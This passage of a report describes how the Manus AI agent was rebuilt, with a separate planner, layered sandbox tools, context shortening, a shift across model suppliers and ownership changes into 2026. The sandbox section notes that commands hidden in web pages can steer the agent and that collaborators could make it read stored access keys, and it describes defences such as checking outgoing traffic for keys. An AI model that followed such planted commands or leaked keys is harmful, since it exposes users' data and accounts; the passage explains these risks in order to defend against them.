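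Ji provides no measurements for these claims. He describes the team's method as guesswork and experiment, and says the team had already rebuilt the agent framework four times. His argument about the cache is the strongest because it follows from published prices. His advice about errors and repetition is plausible, but it comes from one team's experience with 2025 models.

### The rebuilt agent

By October the team had rebuilt Manus a fifth time and dropped the todo.md checklist. Ji said that in March or April, about a third of the actions in some tasks only updated it. In the example above, that would be about 17 of the 50 calls. With the remaining 33, the model would read 693,000 tokens, less than half as many, and the cached price would fall from 59 cents to about 31.

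In the new design, the executor no longer copies the planner's steps into a file. A separate planner agent manages the plan, and the executor calls it like any other tool. Ji liked having a second agent review the work from outside, and pointed out that it could run on a different model. He also listed a knowledge agent and a data services agent, which match the kinds of events in Liao's files. This makes Ji's March description of several agents more believable, although the parts may have worked differently then.

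The tools changed too. Liao's files define 29, and Ji now recommended no more than about 30 for any agent, because a model with too many picks the wrong one or invents one. Manus had cut its own list to between 10 and 20 and moved everything else into the sandbox, in three layers:

1. **Basic functions**, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. The model calls these directly.
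2. **Programs installed in the sandbox**, such as format converters and speech recognition. The model runs them from the command line and can look up how each one works. Tools that connect through MCP are here as well.
3. **Python scripts**, which the model writes to use code packages and paid data services. A script can work through a year of share prices and return only the result, so the prices never enter the context.

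The model reaches the second and third layers through the basic functions, so adding new abilities does not change the tool definitions or invalidate the cache. The team had also tried having the model do everything by writing code, but gave that up because software can force a tool call, though not a whole program, into a valid form.

Ji also explained how Manus shortens a context that has grown too long. Some models accept a million tokens, but he said that most get worse much earlier, often at around 200,000, repeating themselves and slowing down. Manus acts somewhere between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. It first goes through older tool calls, perhaps the oldest half, and removes whatever it can recover from files. If that frees too little space, a model summarises the record by filling in a fixed form, with entries such as the user's goal and the files changed. The software can save the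 full record to a file beforehand. Both steps change earlier text, which invalidates part of the cache, so they are best done rarely and in bulk.

On 16 October 2025, Manus announced version 1.5 and said that the average task now took just under 4 minutes, down from 15 minutes in April. The company did not separate the effects of the new design and newer models. Ji thought the biggest improvements since launch had come from removing parts of the harness and trusting the model more. He had also stopped trusting GAIA, the test Manus used at its launch, because users disliked some of the models that scored well on it. The team now relied most on users' one-to-five-star ratings of finished tasks.

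### The sandbox and the user's own computer

E2B's sandboxes run on Firecracker, software from Amazon's cloud business that creates small virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, though many can share a physical server. E2B reported in 2025 that Manus ran E2B's software on its own computers.

In January 2026, Manus described the lifecycle of its sandboxes without naming E2B. A sleeping sandbox keeps its files, but after 7 days of continuous sleep, or 21 for Manus Pro subscribers, the company may delete it. If the user then returns, Manus creates a new one and restores finished work and uploaded files, but not temporary files or intermediate code.

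The user and the agent have full control of this machine and could even wipe its disk. According to Manus, nothing done inside a sandbox affects the company's service or gives access to the user's account data. If the machine breaks beyond repair, Manus replaces it.

This isolation protects Manus and its other customers, but does much less to protect the data a user puts into the task. Someone who receives a shared task sees only the conversation and the finished files, but a person invited to collaborate can instruct the agent to read or change anything in the sandbox. That may include access keys, which Manus says it sometimes stores there. Manus switches off connections to the user's other services during collaboration, and advises people to start a new task if the old one contains anything sensitive.

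Isolation doesn't stop commands hidden in web pages either, and the instructions in Liao's files had no rule against following them. By October 2025, Ji said, Manus checked outgoing traffic for access keys and required the user to confirm sensitive operations or take over. He thought a company like his could only partly solve the problem of such attacks, and he was working with Anthropic and Google on their models' safeguards. Manus therefore also depended on its model suppliers for some of its security.

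The desktop version, which Manus (2026) introduced on 16 March 2026 as My Computer, has different risks. It can run commands, read local files and use installed programming tools on macOS and Windows, according to Codersera's *Manus AI in 2026* (2026). In a 2025 talk that ZenML summarised, a co-founder had defended the company's earlier cloud-only approach, arguing that an agent on someone's own machine could break it and so had to keep asking for permission.

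The desktop version brings that danger back, and Manus responds by limiting what the agent can access. In the version released in September 2026, the agent works in its own visible area of the screen and uses only the files, browser and apps that the user has approved, according to the company's announcement in Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026).

### From one main supplier to several

The co-founder also said in the talk that the team had chosen Claude after testing every model it could get before the launch. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept working through a long task. The others stopped after one to three steps and answered with whatever they had found. Manus spent $1 million on Claude in its first 14 days. It later moved to Claude 4, which could reason between tool calls without the extra planning step Manus had built for this.

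Users could not see which models Manus was using. In *Manus Experience* (2025), a customer complained that Manus did not label its models. In late June, members of the Manus Discord group were guessing that the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the simpler chat mode on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

By October, Manus was dividing work among models from several suppliers. Ji still considered Anthropic's models the best for agents. He recommended Claude for coding, Google's Gemini for images and other media, and OpenAI's models for difficult mathematics and reasoning. He said the team ran many tests to decide which model should do which part of a task, but he did not say how much work each supplier's models did.

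Switching models partway through a task adds to the bill, because one company's models can't use another's cache. In the earlier example, the context has reached 30,000 tokens by the 26th call. Reading it from Claude's cache would cost about one cent, while processing it with a new model at the same prices would cost nine. It is therefore cheaper to change models between tasks, or to use a different model for separate pieces of work that have their own short context.

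Ji also said that Manus no longer used any open-source models, so it had apparently dropped the fine-tuned Qwen models it used in March. He gave cost as the reason. Running an open-source model cheaply would have required a cache that worked across many servers. The large providers already had such a cache, so their best models could cost Manus less to use than a free open-source model.

The change made Manus less dependent on Anthropic, since losing Claude would no longer have stopped the whole product. But it also left Butterfly Effect without a model it could run itself. In March, the company could have kept running its Qwen models regardless of what its suppliers decided. By October, every model Ji named as a choice for Manus belonged to an American company that could raise its prices or withdraw access.

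### What became of the Qwen partnership

There is little sign that Manus and Alibaba carried out their March 2025 plan to bring all of Manus's functions to Chinese models. By July 2025, Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut jobs in China.

Seasia's *Manus moves HQ to Singapore cuts jobs in China* credits the partnership with one new feature, text-to-video generation. Sacra's *Manus Qwen multimodal and cloud access*, a note for investors, describes favourable access to Alibaba's models and computers. That is hard to reconcile with Ji's account, at least for the agent itself. He ruled out open-source models, and although Manus could still have used one of Alibaba's closed models, he did not mention Alibaba when he listed the models it used. Even for video, the example Manus gave in October 2026 was ByteDance's Seedance 2.5. Neither partner seems to have announced an end to the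 arrangement.

### The models in use in late 2026

Butterfly Effect has not disclosed which language models now run Manus. There is no evidence that it switched to Meta's models after Meta bought it. The company announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August, that it would soon be independent again, and it formally resumed independent operations on 1 September. Manus 2.0 followed on 28 September with a new harness called Cascade. The company said that, in one configuration, Cascade used 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system and cost 32% less to run. The announcement does not name the models in that test.

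In October the company said only that Manus "picks the best LLM model for each part of the task". The company has not disclosed how Manus selects models, which ones the planner and executor use, or what share of the work goes to each supplier's models.

The one exception is a feature called Flex, which since 29 September 2026 has let users connect their own account with a model provider and choose the main model themselves. The provider bills them for the model, and Manus charges for the other services. The first partners were OpenRouter, Fireworks and Modal, which together offer models from many companies. Flex shows that the harness can work with a wide range of models, but it doesn't show which ones Manus selects for other users.

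A better clue is Manus's *AI capabilities*, a page about adding AI features to apps built with Manus. It offers ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none from Meta or Alibaba. One of the ten is Claude Opus 4.7, so Manus could still supply Claude to its customers at some point in 2026. The page is undated and does not cover the agent itself, but it would be a little surprising if Manus sold Claude to its customers and had no access to it for its own agent.

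Anthropic tightened its limits on Chinese-owned customers in September 2025, which made access to Claude a concern for Manus. Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year* mentions the limits as background to Manus's move away from China, but does not report that Manus lost Claude. Manus seems to have kept its access, since Ji was still describing Claude as part of Manus in October, and the list of models for apps also suggests this.

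The end of Meta's ownership raised again the question of whether Manus's ownership complies with Anthropic's rules. 宋 (2026) reports in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* that Tencent, ZhenFund and other earlier Chinese shareholders bought the company back. It is unclear how much of Manus Chinese investors now own, or whether Anthropic has assessed the new ownership.
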